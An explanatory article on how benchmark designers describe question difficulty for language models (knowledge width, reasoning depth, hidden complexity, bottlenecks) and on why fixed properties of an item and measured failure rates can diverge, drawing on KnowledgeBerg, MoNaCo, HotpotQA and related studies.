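# Question difficulty factors and what they show about why language models fail

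## What difficulty factors and bottlenecks are

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions that researchers use to measure what language models can do. Each question, with its scored answer, is an item. Researchers can see from the total score how often a model fails, but many also want to know why. One common method is to describe every item by properties that should make it harder, such as the number of facts it requires, and then look at how accuracy changes with those properties. A difficulty factor is a property of this kind that is fixed before any model is tested on the item.

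*KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of questions that look easier than they are. One version of its leading example is "Which domain is most common across the 88 IAU constellations?" The International Astronomical Union (IAU) recognises 88 constellations, and "domain" presumably means the kind of thing a constellation depicts, such as an animal or an instrument. To answer this ten-word question in the intended way, a solver needs the entire list, then has to classify the constellations, group them, count each group and compare the counts. No single constellation matters much, but a solver who forgets a dozen may pick the wrong group.

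The 88 constellations are this item's required set, the complete list of things that the designer expects a solver to know. KnowledgeBerg calls this set the "universe". Three difficulty factors are the size of the set, the number of steps from the list to the answer, and the contrast between the question's ten plain words and the hidden work needed to answer it. The definition uses "expects" because a solver may not need the whole list. Someone who once read that one kind of constellation outnumbers the others could answer from that fact alone.

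### Two meanings of "difficult"

Anyone can count the constellations without running a model. The other way to find out whether an item is hard is to measure its empirical difficulty, by giving it to test-takers and seeing how many fail. For Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, the Stanford AIMS Lab publishes a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. Each cell is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't. The share of ones in a column is the item's solve rate, and a low solve rate means high empirical difficulty.

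Educational testing has long measured difficulty this way. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) ranks examination items by the share of examinees who answered them correctly, from percentile 0 for the largest share to percentile 100 for the smallest. Item response theory, a more elaborate method in the same tradition, uses all the test-takers' answers to estimate each person's ability and each item's difficulty together. Some designers of AI benchmarks have adopted this approach directly. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) defines the difficulty of a problem as the probability that a given model fails it, once the problem has passed checks for clarity and fairness.

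Such measures are good for ranking items and picking out the informative ones, but they cannot explain why a model failed. If an item counts as hard because models fail it, then saying that models fail it because it is hard is circular. Park, Kim and Kim (2026) warn in *KCSAT-ML* that without an outside signal, difficulty "collapses into whatever the model finds hard". A difficulty factor avoids this circularity because it can turn out to be irrelevant to failure. The constellation item has 88 members in its required set however models answer it, so results could refute the claim that models do worse when the required set is large.

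Human failure rates are a halfway case, because they help predict which items models will fail but don't show what makes those items hard. Park and colleagues collected 339 mathematics items from the Korean college entrance examination, each with an official error rate from cohorts of hundreds of thousands of examinees. These rates existed before any model saw the items, so they are a fair measure to compare models against. When models had to answer without extended reasoning, the human error rate accounted for 27% of the variation in average model accuracy between items, while the points that examiners had assigned accounted for 15%. With extended reasoning, the figures were 18% and 5%. The examiners' points are closer in spirit to a difficulty factor but were worse predictors, so a property that could explain failure may still be only weakly correlated with it.

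Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced ADeLe, a more systematic attempt to rate items by inspection, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. It has 18 scales, including logical reasoning, several branches of knowledge and volume of material, each with a written rubric that defines levels from 0 to 5 and above. A language model applies the rubrics to the items. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), who use the same scales in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, say the ratings describe what an item requires, "independent of who answers it". The rater sees the item and its scoring rules but no model's answers.

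Ratings like these allow simple explanations of failure. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, facing an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The second demand exceeds the second ability, so one would predict failure and name the second ability as the reason. They call this causal explanation, but the comparison alone doesn't establish a cause. Items with a high demand on one scale may differ from other items in ways that no scale records, and one of those differences may cause the failure.

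### What a bottleneck is

Benchmark designers are interested in difficulty factors mainly because they can help identify the bottleneck. Answering an item may take several stages, such as recalling facts and then reasoning over them. The bottleneck is the stage that would raise accuracy most if it alone were fixed. This definition is counterfactual because it depends on the effect of a change that may not have been made yet.

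An average score cannot show which bottleneck limits a model. In an invented example, a model answers correctly only when it both recalls all the facts and reasons correctly, and the two successes are independent. One model recalls the facts for 50% of items and reasons correctly on 90%, so it scores 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. A second model recalls the facts for 90% and reasons correctly on 50%, so it also scores 45%. If both models are given the facts, the first rises to 90% but the second reaches only 50%, because the first was limited mainly by recall and the second by reasoning.

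In a third model, each stage succeeds half the time, so the model scores 25%. Repairing either stage alone raises the score to 50%, a gain of 25 points, while repairing both raises it to 100%, a gain of 75. The joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains by 25 points. This excess is an interaction, and when it is large, looking for a single bottleneck can be a mistake. Here the two stages are equally weak, and repairing only one achieves a third of the gain from repairing both.

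Engineers used the counterfactual definition on systems made of separate components before anyone applied it to large language models. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studied a program that captioned photographs in three steps. A visual detector listed words for what it found in the image, a language component turned the words into candidate sentences, and a reranker chose the best one. Only 57.8% of 1,000 test images received a satisfactory caption, but the developers couldn't tell from that figure which component to work on. So Nushi and colleagues paid crowdworkers to correct the output of one component at a time, fed the corrected output back into the program, and had crowdworkers judge the new captions. Fixing the language component improved results by 3%, fixing the detector by 18%, and fixing the reranker by 27%, although the designers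 had assumed that the detector was the better place to invest.

The same study shows how repairs can mislead. In one case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the language component assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person. Nushi and colleagues also point out that when neighbouring components depend closely on each other, fixing only one may not help, even when fixing both helps a great deal.

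For this reason, a repair that fails to help is weaker evidence than one that succeeds. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) makes this a rule for auditing automated agents. If replacing a component with a perfect version raises performance, that component was holding the system back. If performance doesn't rise, the verdict is "unresolved", because a later component may be losing the improvement. The paper's test system was an investment agent, with no language model in it, operating in a simulated market. Giving the agent perfect knowledge of the state of the market brought no detectable gain. The component that received this knowledge preserved only 29% of the difference in average returns between good times and crises, and bypassing that component restored performance.

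A language model answering the constellation question has no such separate components whose outputs an experimenter can correct. "Recalling" and "reasoning" are an analyst's description of the task, and the model may not divide the work that way. An experimenter can still make some repairs from outside, such as listing all 88 constellations in the prompt. Other repairs are only partial, since telling the model to work step by step may reduce counting errors but does not guarantee a correct count. Difficulty factors are attractive partly because they seem to avoid this problem. If accuracy falls as the required set grows, one might conclude, without repairing anything, that recall is the weak stage.

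### KnowledgeBerg

KnowledgeBerg draws that kind of conclusion from three difficulty factors at once. It starts from 1,183 enumeration questions, which ask a model to list every member of a set. Zhang and colleagues compiled the sets by hand from scientific ontologies, textbooks, government and institutional documents and official reference sites, adding Wikipedia lists where they were stable and well cited. They left out disputed topics such as territorial claims. The sets have 5 to 161 members, with a median of 12, so the set of constellations is unusually large.

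These lists yield 4,800 multiple-choice reasoning questions, about four per list. Each question applies a chain of two to eight operations, such as filtering, counting, ordering or comparing, to a set. One list, from training materials of the US National Cancer Institute, contains eight parts of the alimentary tract, from the mouth to the anus. In the reasoning question built on it, the solver must compare the number of parts before the stomach with the number after it. Three come before and four after, so the correct option is that the second group is larger by exactly one.

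OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted the reasoning questions from prompts that specified the list and the operations. Two annotators independently judged each draft, and their disagreements were adjudicated before a final revision. Every question has 8 to 10 options and one correct answer, so random guessing would be correct 10% to 12.5% of the time. The questions cover 10 domains, including sports, law, transport and the calendar. The largest domain is life science, health and food, with about a quarter of the questions. Google Translate translated the English originals into 16 more languages. Automatic checks confirmed the language and script of the translations, but native speakers did not review them comprehensively, so the English results are safer to interpret.

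Some of the required sets are less clear-cut than the constellations. One enumeration question asks for the "important parts and terms" of a railway switch assembly in India, and its official answer has ten entries, including "bolts" and "length of switch". A railway engineer could reasonably produce a longer or shorter list. A wrong answer to a question like this may show only that the model differed from the official answer on which parts and terms count as important.

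Zhang and colleagues released their results in April 2026 and published them that July in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Their main panel was 11 open models with 0.8 to 70 billion parameters. On the enumeration questions, the models' F1 scores ranged from 5.26 to 36.88 out of 100. F1 combines the share of listed entries that belong to the set with the share of the set that the model listed. On the reasoning questions, accuracy ranged from 16.00% to 44.19%. The scoring program looked for the chosen option in a prescribed format and counted unreadable answers as wrong, so the lowest scores may partly reflect formatting errors.

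These models were well below the strongest of late 2026. Two closed models in the original study did better when they wrote out their reasoning first (chain of thought), with DeepSeek-Chat reaching 48.39% and Gemini-3-Flash 65.24%. Nobody appears to have published KnowledgeBerg scores for newer models. The strongest models are now good at factual recall. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly on the October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests recall across many professional fields. That test does not require set operations over complete lists, so its scores cannot replace KnowledgeBerg scores, but the result is a reason to treat the April numbers as describing smaller and older models.

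The models in the panel that were best at enumeration were often not the best at answering reasoning questions. Mistral-Small-24B had the second-highest enumeration score, 33.26, but answered only 19.88% of the reasoning questions correctly. Qwen3.5-27B did best on the reasoning questions with an enumeration score of 12.16. Missing facts alone can hardly explain this pattern, so Zhang and colleagues divided the path to an answer into three stages, each with its own difficulty factor.

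| Stage | What has to go right | Failure on the constellation question | Paired difficulty factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model has the facts | It knows only 60 of the 88 constellations | Knowledge width: the size of the required set |
| Awareness | It recognises which facts the question needs | It answers from a few famous constellations | Iceberg Gap: a score for how much a simple wording hides |
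| Application | It uses those facts correctly | It has the full list but miscounts a group | Reasoning depth: the number of dependent steps |

The stages describe what might go wrong inside a model, while the factors describe the items. Zhang and colleagues link the two cautiously, describing width as "most closely associated" with completeness and depth with application, and the Iceberg Gap as "intended to probe" awareness. These links are hypotheses, and a factor could affect more than one stage. For instance, a longer list gives a model more to recall, sort and count, so a large required set could strain application as well as completeness.

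## Knowledge width: how many facts a question requires

Knowledge width is the number of members in an item's required set, written |U| for a required set U. The constellation question has a width of 88, and the alimentary tract question has a width of 8.

KnowledgeBerg's mean width is 18, well above the median of 12, because a few of its lists are very long. To limit their influence, Zhang and colleagues use log(1 + |U|), where |U| is the width, when they combine width with other measures. With natural logarithms, the smallest width, 5, becomes 1.8, the median becomes 2.6 and the largest, 161, becomes 5.1. The longest list is 32 times as long as the shortest, but its logged width is less than three times as large. Adding 1 keeps the formula defined for an empty set, since zero has no logarithm.

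Taking the logarithm of width doesn't affect the Iceberg Gap, KnowledgeBerg's score for hidden complexity. This is because Zhang and colleagues compute the score after converting each logged width to its percentile rank among all the items they compare, and logarithms don't change the order of the items. The logarithm would matter in an average or a regression, where doubling the width from 5 to 10 would count about as much as doubling it from 80 to 160.

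### What counts as one fact

Width counts members, but a solver may need several facts about each one. Finding the most common domain among the 88 constellations requires knowing each one's name and domain.

MoNaCo, a benchmark of 1,315 questions published in January 2026, provides a finer count of the facts each question requires. Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues had crowdworkers write questions that a particular kind of person, such as a history professor or an amateur chef, might ask. One question is whether women are more likely to lead left-wing parties than right-wing ones in European countries. Answering it requires listing the parties in each country and finding each party's political position and its leader's gender, using evidence from 719 Wikipedia pages. Other workers broke each question into steps and answered the smaller questions, about 90,000 in all, so the benchmark includes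 the intermediate facts needed for each answer.

The median MoNaCo question has 53 of these intermediate answers, drawn from 12 pages. The means are much higher, at 152.5 answers and 43.3 pages, because some questions are very large. The median width is about four times as large when counted in answers as when counted in pages, so widths from two benchmarks are comparable only if both count the same unit.

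Wolfson and colleagues tested 15 models without giving them any documents. The best, OpenAI's o3, reached an F1 score of 61.2%, and scores fell as the number of intermediate answers or pages rose. o3 and GPT-5 scored about the same as the other models on questions that needed few pages, but much higher on questions that needed more than 20. When the researchers put all the evidence in the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose from 49.0% to just 58.7%, so missing facts were only part of the problem.

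### Obscure facts and scattered evidence

Width counts the facts a question requires, however well known or obscure they are. *The Canonical Order Problem* (Schrader, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) had models list the members of 37 well-known sets, including the US presidents, the chemical elements and the 88 constellations. Google's Gemma-3 27B averaged an F1 of 85% on the sets with more than 50 members. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on lists of only 3 to 10 entries, but many of the lists were obscure, such as the award nominations for the stunts in *John Wick: Chapter 4*. No model scored above 37% without extended reasoning. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the ListQA score also depends on formatting and on details about each entry, but they suggest that a short list of obscure facts can be harder than a long list of famous ones.

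*LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how obscure a person, place or thing is by counting the Wikipedia pages that link to its page. It uses this count to build 544 questions for AI agents that search the web. Each question describes a small network of obscure entities without naming them, and the agent must identify them. The networks average 8.9 entities, fewer than the median KnowledgeBerg list contains. The hidden entities in BrowseComp, an older benchmark of human-written questions about hard-to-find facts, have many more incoming links. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 59% of BrowseComp's questions correctly but only 10% of LoHoSearch's.

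Obscurity may not be the only reason for that gap. Zhao and colleagues also chose clues that fit many candidates, and they discarded questions that another DeepSeek model answered correctly in repeated trials. The number of candidates that fit a clue, which they call the search space, differs from width. An agent may have to rule out hundreds of people who fit a vague description but need only a few facts to confirm the right one.

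For systems that look up documents before answering, difficulty also depends on whether a useful document exists. *Measuring Retrieval Complexity in Question Answering Systems* (Gabburo, Jedema and colleagues, 2024) compares "Are lions bigger than tigers?" with "Are lions bigger than freezers?" Each question requires two sizes, so both have a width of 2. Many pages compare lions with tigers, but hardly any compare lions with freezers. A question has high retrieval complexity when no single retrieved document answers it and the relevant information is scattered over several. The measure depends on the document collection and the search method, so the same question can be complex for one system and simple for another. A question that asks for all 88 constellations is very wide, but it can have low retrieval complexity because a single page may list them all.

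When a model is given a long text that contains the facts, researchers look at how much of the text matters and where the relevant parts are. *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (2024) separates scope, the minimum amount of information needed, from dispersion, the difficulty of finding it. Counting the syllables in a document has large scope, because every word matters, but low dispersion, because there is nothing to search for. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) turns these ideas into formulas for the share of a text that is evidence and for how widely that evidence is spread. Neither formula gives width, because twelve facts might fill half of a short memo or a thousandth of a long report.

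### Nominal and effective width

An item's nominal width is the number of facts its designer recorded as required. This can differ greatly from its effective width, which is the smallest number of facts, excluding the answer itself, that is enough to determine the answer.

The reasoning question built on KnowledgeBerg's list of Indian railway switch terms has a nominal width of 10. The solver has to compare the number of "pure-rail" entries, which the question gives as the stock rail and the tongue rail, with the number of other entries. There are eight others, so the correct option is that the other group is larger by exactly six. The solver can work this out knowing only that the list has ten entries, without knowing what the other eight are, so the effective width is 1.

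A solver may not even need to know the total. Two of the eight options are impossible, because a group of two cannot outnumber another group by five or six. The other six options would be correct if the list had 4, 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12 entries, and ten is a natural guess. A solver who lists ten entries and counts them will choose the right option even if three of the entries are invented. Someone who correctly remembers only nine will choose the wrong one. A correct answer to this item is therefore poor evidence that a model knows the list.

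This analysis treats the total as a separate fact that a solver could know. A solver that knew only the individual entries would have to recall and count all ten. A model trained on web text may have seen totals and other summaries as well as full lists, so a question's effective width depends partly on the training data.

The number of facts required also depends on the form of the question. To answer "Is there any constellation that depicts a musical instrument?", a solver needs only one example, such as Lyra, the lyre. To answer "How many constellations depict musical instruments?", it has to check all 88, since any constellation it skipped could change the count. When the answer to an "is there any" question is no, the solver also has to check every member. The original question about the most common domain falls in between, because a solver can stop once the leading group is ahead by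 more than the number of constellations still to be classified. A similar measure in complexity theory is certificate complexity, the smallest number of inputs that fixes the value of a function.

KnowledgeBerg's results suggest that nominal width often overstates how much a model has to recall. Qwen3.5-27B's enumeration score was 12.16, so it can have produced at most about 12% of the lists perfectly. If it had answered a reasoning question correctly whenever it could produce the whole list, and otherwise guessed among the eight options, its accuracy would have been at most about 23%. Its actual accuracy was 44%, so it must have answered many questions correctly without being able to write out the full list.

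Those questions may have had a small effective width, or the model may have known members that it failed to list. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models can fail to list items they recognize even when the task requires no recall. They showed models 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The largest model in their main series, with 72 billion parameters, scored an F1 of 0.77 when judging the words one at a time and 0.48 when listing all the words that fit. Most of the list errors were omissions.

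### The chance of recalling a whole set

For questions that need the whole set, a simple probability model shows why width should matter. Suppose a language model recalls each of the w members independently with probability r. The probability that it recalls all of them is then r^w.

| Width | r = 0.90 | r = 0.95 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 12 | 28% | 54% | 89% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 61% |
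| 88 | less than 0.1% | 1% | 41% |

When r is 0.95, the model recalls all of a 12-member set about half the time and all of a 50-member set only 8% of the time. It is no worse at recalling any one member of the larger set, but it has more chances to miss one. So a fall in accuracy as width increases does not by itself show that models know less about large sets. The table also shows that a small improvement in r can greatly increase the chance of recalling a whole set. An even chance of recalling all 88 constellations requires an r of about 0.992.

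Under this model, the logarithm of the success rate falls linearly with raw width. The relationship is not linear in logged width, which treats each doubling as an equal step. Logging width is a convenient way to handle a few very long lists, but there is no reason to prefer it under the recall model.

The model assumes that r is the same for short and long lists, but MoNaCo's data show that it sometimes differs. Wolfson and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the 8,549 lists that were intermediate answers. If r were constant, GPT-4o would recall the same average share of members at every list length.

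| Members in the list | Share recalled by GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| 2–5 | 61% |
| 6–10 | 66% |
| 11–20 | 62% |
| 21–100 | 54% |
| 101–500 | 28% |
| More than 500 | 2.5% |

The share of list members that GPT-4o recalled is roughly constant for lists of up to 20 members and then drops. Longer lists may contain more obscure members, but GPT-4o may also have stopped writing too soon. About 80% of the entries it gave for the longest lists were correct. Llama 3-70B recalled less than GPT-4o on short lists but recalled 19% of the members of the longest ones. This pattern seems to reflect a difference in when the models stop more than a difference in what they know, although only 18 lists had more than 500 members.

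Chen and colleagues write the probability of producing a list in a way that includes stopping. For a list of k members, e₁ to eₖ, it is

P(e₁) × P(e₂ | e₁) × … × P(eₖ | e₁, …, eₖ₋₁) × P(stop | e₁, …, eₖ).

The vertical bar means "given". Each new entry depends on the entries already written, and after the last one the model has to stop. The r^w model replaces all the conditional probabilities with a single number and leaves out the stopping step.

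The assumption that a model recalls each fact independently fails most clearly when the model has memorised a list as a sequence. Schrader and colleagues found that models tend to reproduce well-known sets in a customary order, such as alphabetical or chronological. When Gemma-3 27B wrote its lists from scratch, its F1 was 86% for sets with fewer than 15 members and 85% for sets with more than 50. When the researchers began its answer with several members in shuffled order and let it continue, its F1 fell to 84% on the small sets and 58% on the large ones. If the model recalled each member independently, the order of the earlier entries should not have mattered.

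This kind of dependence can make r^w badly wrong. Suppose again that a model has a 95% chance of recalling each of 12 members. If it always recalls either the whole list or none of it, the chance of complete recall is 95%. If it never misses more than one member, the chance is 1 − 12 × 0.05, or 40%. The 54% given by r^w, which assumes independence, lies between these limits. For 50 members, the chance could be anywhere from 0% to 95%, so the recall rate for single members is a poor predictor of how often a model will recall a large set completely.

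### Estimating width when no list exists

Most benchmarks do not list the facts each question requires. To compare KnowledgeBerg with them, Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to estimate how many entities a solver must know "as a complete set", and to reply with only an integer. Their main text describes two steps, in which the model identifies the domain and then estimates the size of the set, but the appendix contains only one prompt. They report checking the model's estimates of reasoning depth against human annotations but mention no such check for width.

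Two of the prompt's three example questions already contain a number ("the 20 amino acids" and "the 88 IAU constellations"), so a model could learn to copy a number from the question, which doesn't work when the question has none. The amino acid example asks which of the 20 are essential. It also shows that the estimate can overstate effective width, because someone who has memorised the nine essential amino acids doesn't need the other eleven.

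The model may also get the size of the set wrong. *Class Cardinality Comparison as a Fermi Problem* (2023) describes GPT-3 as "completely off" when estimating how many members a class has. Current models are much better at recalling facts, but they can still miscount. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), seven open-weight chat models counted the words in a list in the prompt, and their wrong answers followed different patterns. Estimates of width could therefore vary by model.

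Random errors in the width estimates would mostly make the relation between width and accuracy harder to see. It would be more serious if the estimating model gave low numbers for large sets it knows little about. Other models probably know little about those sets too, and will often fail on questions about them. Some of the hardest wide questions would then be recorded as narrow, and width would seem to matter less than it does. KnowledgeBerg's own items avoid this problem because their widths come from the lists.

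Human annotation is more reliable, but it is expensive and still inexact. For MoNaCo's list questions, Wolfson and colleagues collected lists from different workers until two overlapped by more than 77% and differed in length by less than a quarter. A list of 10 members and a list of 12 that includes all 10 would therefore count as agreeing.

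## Reasoning depth: how long the chain of inference is

Reasoning depth is the number of steps in the longest chain from the facts to the answer, where each step needs the result of the one before. Qin and colleagues recorded depth for all 6,550 questions in LURCH, their benchmark of questions about long documents. One of them is "Which film was released first, Bichunmoo or Musa?" A solver has to look up two release years and compare them, which takes three steps. The lookups don't depend on each other, but the comparison needs both years, so the question has a depth of 2. If the question named a third film, the solver would have to look up one more year, but the depth would still be 2.

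### Four ways to count steps

The words "depth", "hops" and "steps" cover at least four different counts, which can disagree about the same question.

A hop is a move from one piece of information to the next. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade et al., 2025) counts one hop for each document that supplies evidence. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du et al., 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which each hop starts from the result of the last. "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" has two hops in this sense, because the solver must identify the instructor before looking for the teacher. The instructor is a bridge entity, an unnamed person or thing that connects two hops. The film question has two hops by the document count if each film has its own page, but it has no bridge entity.

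The total number of operations includes every lookup, calculation and comparison in a solution, and it usually grows with knowledge width. Classifying the 88 constellations one by one takes 88 operations but adds only one step to the depth, because the solver can classify them in any order.

KnowledgeBerg measures reasoning depth by program length, the number of set operations, such as filtering or counting, that turn a list into an answer. Zhang and colleagues define depth as the longest path through these operations, but all their programs are linear, so the longest path includes every operation and depth equals program length. The programs have a mean length of 3.68 operations and a median of 4.

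Qin and colleagues measure depth directly, as the longest path through a graph that links each step of a solution to the steps that use its result. They count lookups as steps, so an answer read straight from a document has a depth of 1. KnowledgeBerg's programs start from the complete list, and recalling that list doesn't count as an operation. A KnowledgeBerg question with a recorded depth of 3 would therefore usually have a depth of 4 under Qin and colleagues' rules.

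A linear program can also hide branches. KnowledgeBerg's question about the alimentary tract is whether more parts come before the stomach or after it. One could write the solution as three operations (divide the list at the stomach, count both groups, compare the counts) or as five (select the earlier parts, count them, select the later parts, count them, compare the counts). The longest path has three operations in both versions, because the two counts don't depend on each other. Someone who treated the five operations as a single chain would record a depth of 5.

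The table compares the other three counts for the film question and two examples from Yadav and colleagues.

| Question | Documents used (hops) | Operations | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the founder of Versus die? | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Which film was released first, Bichunmoo or Musa? | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Are the directors of *FAQ: Frequently Asked Questions* and *The Big Money* from the same country? | 4 | 5 | 3 |

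### Why the steps a model writes are not a difficulty factor

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The number of steps a model writes describes its attempt at an item, so it can change even when the item, and therefore its depth, stays the same.

*An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2025) gave six models the same 100 programming tasks and told them to set out their reasoning in numbered steps. The average ranged from 5.0 steps per task for Alibaba's QwQ to 8.2 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

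The relation between written steps and success also differed between models. On the 14 tasks that the benchmark classes as hard, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking tended to succeed when it wrote more steps, with a rank correlation of 0.79. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ tended to succeed when they wrote fewer, with correlations of −0.58 and −0.52. On the other 86 tasks, the correlations were all close to zero. Gemini solved only four of the hard tasks and DeepSeek-R1 only two, so the difference in sign may be partly chance. Still, there is no reason to expect the same sign for every model, because a model may write a long solution when it is working carefully or when it is making no progress.

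Models also write steps they don't need. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, stopped models at every point in their written reasoning, including before the first step, and forced them to answer. One model, VL-Rethinker, wrote an average of 15 steps per question on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. It answered 83.6% of the questions correctly with its full reasoning and 82.4% with none. On another 7.1%, it gave the right answer at some intermediate point and a wrong one at the end. Some of those intermediate answers may have been lucky, because every stop gave the model another chance to guess.

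Caldarella and colleagues propose measuring a question's difficulty by the shortest stretch of reasoning after which the model answers correctly. This removes the padding, but the result is still a kind of empirical difficulty because, as they acknowledge, it depends on the model.

Jung and Jung (2025), in *Reasoning Steps as Curriculum*, take the opposite view. They propose counting the steps that a strong "teacher" model writes for each problem, then training other models on the problems in order from fewest steps to most. The count would exist before anyone tested the other models, so it could formally serve as a difficulty factor, but it would reflect the teacher's habits as well as the problem's structure. Jung and Jung predict that different teachers will give similar results if they all number their steps, but they haven't tested this. Xue and colleagues' models did number their steps,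 but their average step counts differed by more than half. The models may still have ranked the tasks in a similar order, which would be enough for arranging training problems.

### How well annotators agree on depth

KnowledgeBerg's designers know the intended depth of each question because they start with a program and base the question on it. When people write questions without a program, the steps have to be reconstructed. Qin and colleagues used two language models for this, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. Given the question, the correct answer and the relevant evidence, each model built a graph of the shortest route from the evidence to the answer. The instructions allowed one operation per step and excluded steps that only check earlier work. Counting or comparing many items was a single step.

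| Difference between the two models | Depth | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 46.7% |
| One | 31.6% | 37.1% |
| Two or more | 2.8% | 16.3% |
| Rank correlation | 0.48 | 0.56 |

The models assigned the same depth to about two thirds of the questions. This overstates the measure's reliability, because depth takes only a few common values. About 35% of LURCH's questions have a depth of 1, so two annotators would often agree by chance. The rank correlation of 0.48 shows only moderate agreement about which questions are deeper. The models assigned the same total number of steps less often, but their rankings of the questions by total steps were slightly more consistent.

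Two people then checked the graphs for 40 questions, half of which had received different depths from the two models. One of them found both graphs acceptable for 38 of the 40. The other preferred one graph in 17 of the 20 disagreements, and chose Gemini's in 14 of those 17. Qin and colleagues therefore used Gemini's graphs for the whole benchmark. The first checker's verdicts suggest that some questions have more than one defensible depth. If so, better annotators would not remove all the disagreement.

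As with width, random annotation errors make any relation between depth and accuracy look weaker than it is. If the two models' errors were independent and similar in size, the standard correction for measurement error implies that the measured correlation would be about 30% weaker than the true one. Qin and colleagues still found lower scores on deeper questions.

### How errors compound

The simplest reason depth should matter is that every step is another chance to go wrong. Suppose a solution has d steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single error makes the answer wrong. The probability of success is then p^d, which has the same form as r^w, the chance of recalling all w members of a set. If p is 0.95, the solver succeeds 90% of the time with two steps, 81% with four and 66% with eight. If p is 0.99, it succeeds 92% of the time with eight steps.

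The exponent equals the depth, or the length of the longest path, only when the steps form a single chain. In the film question, both lookups and the comparison have to succeed, so the predicted accuracy is 0.95³, or 86%, although the depth is 2. For the question about the two directors, it is 0.95⁵, or 77%, although the depth is 3. If compounding errors were the only cause of failure, the total number of operations would predict accuracy better than depth would.

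The model also assumes that all steps are equally hard. If three steps succeed 99%, 99% and 60% of the time, the solver succeeds 59% of the time, and the 60% step causes almost all of the failures. Adding another 99% step would lower the success rate by less than one percentage point, while adding another 60% step would lower it to 35%.

Self-correction can make accuracy fall more slowly as the number of steps grows. Suppose a solver makes an error on 5% of steps but corrects 80% of those errors. Its effective success rate per step is 99%, so it completes eight steps correctly 92% of the time instead of 66%. Some errors also don't affect the final answer. If the question is which of two films came out first, a solver that dates the earlier film a year too early will still answer correctly.

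Yadav and colleagues' results show that a single p can fit real data poorly. They annotated the written reasoning of six models on questions that came with supporting documents, and called the reasoning fully correct if it used exactly the required number of hops and got each one right. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the share of fully correct reasoning fell from 53% with two hops to 16% with three and 9% with four. A success rate of 53% over two hops implies a p of 0.73, and with that p the share would have fallen only to 39% with three hops and 28% with four.

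Part of the reason may be the scoring, which counts unnecessary hops as failures even when the final answer is right. Smaller models often consulted irrelevant documents on the longer questions. The 70-billion-parameter version of the same model was much steadier as the number of hops grew. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was steady up to three hops, but at four it brought in irrelevant documents too early in 45% of cases. The samples were also small. The four-hop percentages for different models (9%, 45% and 73%) match 1, 5 and 8 out of 11, so there may have been only 11 four-hop questions.

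The kind of step seems to matter at least as much as the number of steps. All six models reasoned fully correctly on 94% to 100% of questions like the one about the two directors, which requires four documents. The 9% result presumably comes mostly from other kinds of four-hop question. The hardest kind of question left a connecting relation unstated, as in "Who is the grandchild of Dambar Shah?" The documents state only that Dambar Shah was Krishna Shah's father and that Krishna was Rudra's father. The smallest model (7 billion parameters) got only 10% of such questions right.

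### Shortcuts

A worked solution shows that a certain number of steps is enough, but a solver may find a shorter route. Annotated depth is therefore an upper bound on the depth a question requires, provided the annotator hasn't left out a necessary step. In KnowledgeBerg's railway question, for example, a solver who knows the length of the list can replace the classifying and counting with two subtractions.

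Researchers learned how common shortcuts can be from *HotpotQA* (2018), a large set of questions that crowdworkers wrote to require two Wikipedia paragraphs. *HotpotQA* reports a review of 100 questions, 42% of which were judged to require a chain through a bridge entity. In the standard test, the solver receives the two relevant paragraphs mixed with eight irrelevant ones.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that read each paragraph separately and so could not combine information from two paragraphs. It scored an F1 of 67, while the best published system at the time scored 70. For example, one question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. A solver is meant to learn that the reserve protects bonobos and then find the bonobo's former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. But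 only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so the solver can find the name there without first learning which animal the reserve protects.

People could take the same shortcuts. On 200 questions with a bridge entity, they scored an F1 of 87 with all ten paragraphs and 82 without one of the two relevant ones. Min and colleagues then inspected 100 such questions by hand and found that only 27 required more than one hop. In 35 the irrelevant paragraphs were too easy to rule out, and 26 contained more clues than a solver needed. Eight never needed a second hop, and four had faulty answers. Many questions that compared two things were harder to answer with a shortcut, and the model scored close to chance on those. Min and colleagues note that Chen and Durrett reported similar findings in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019).

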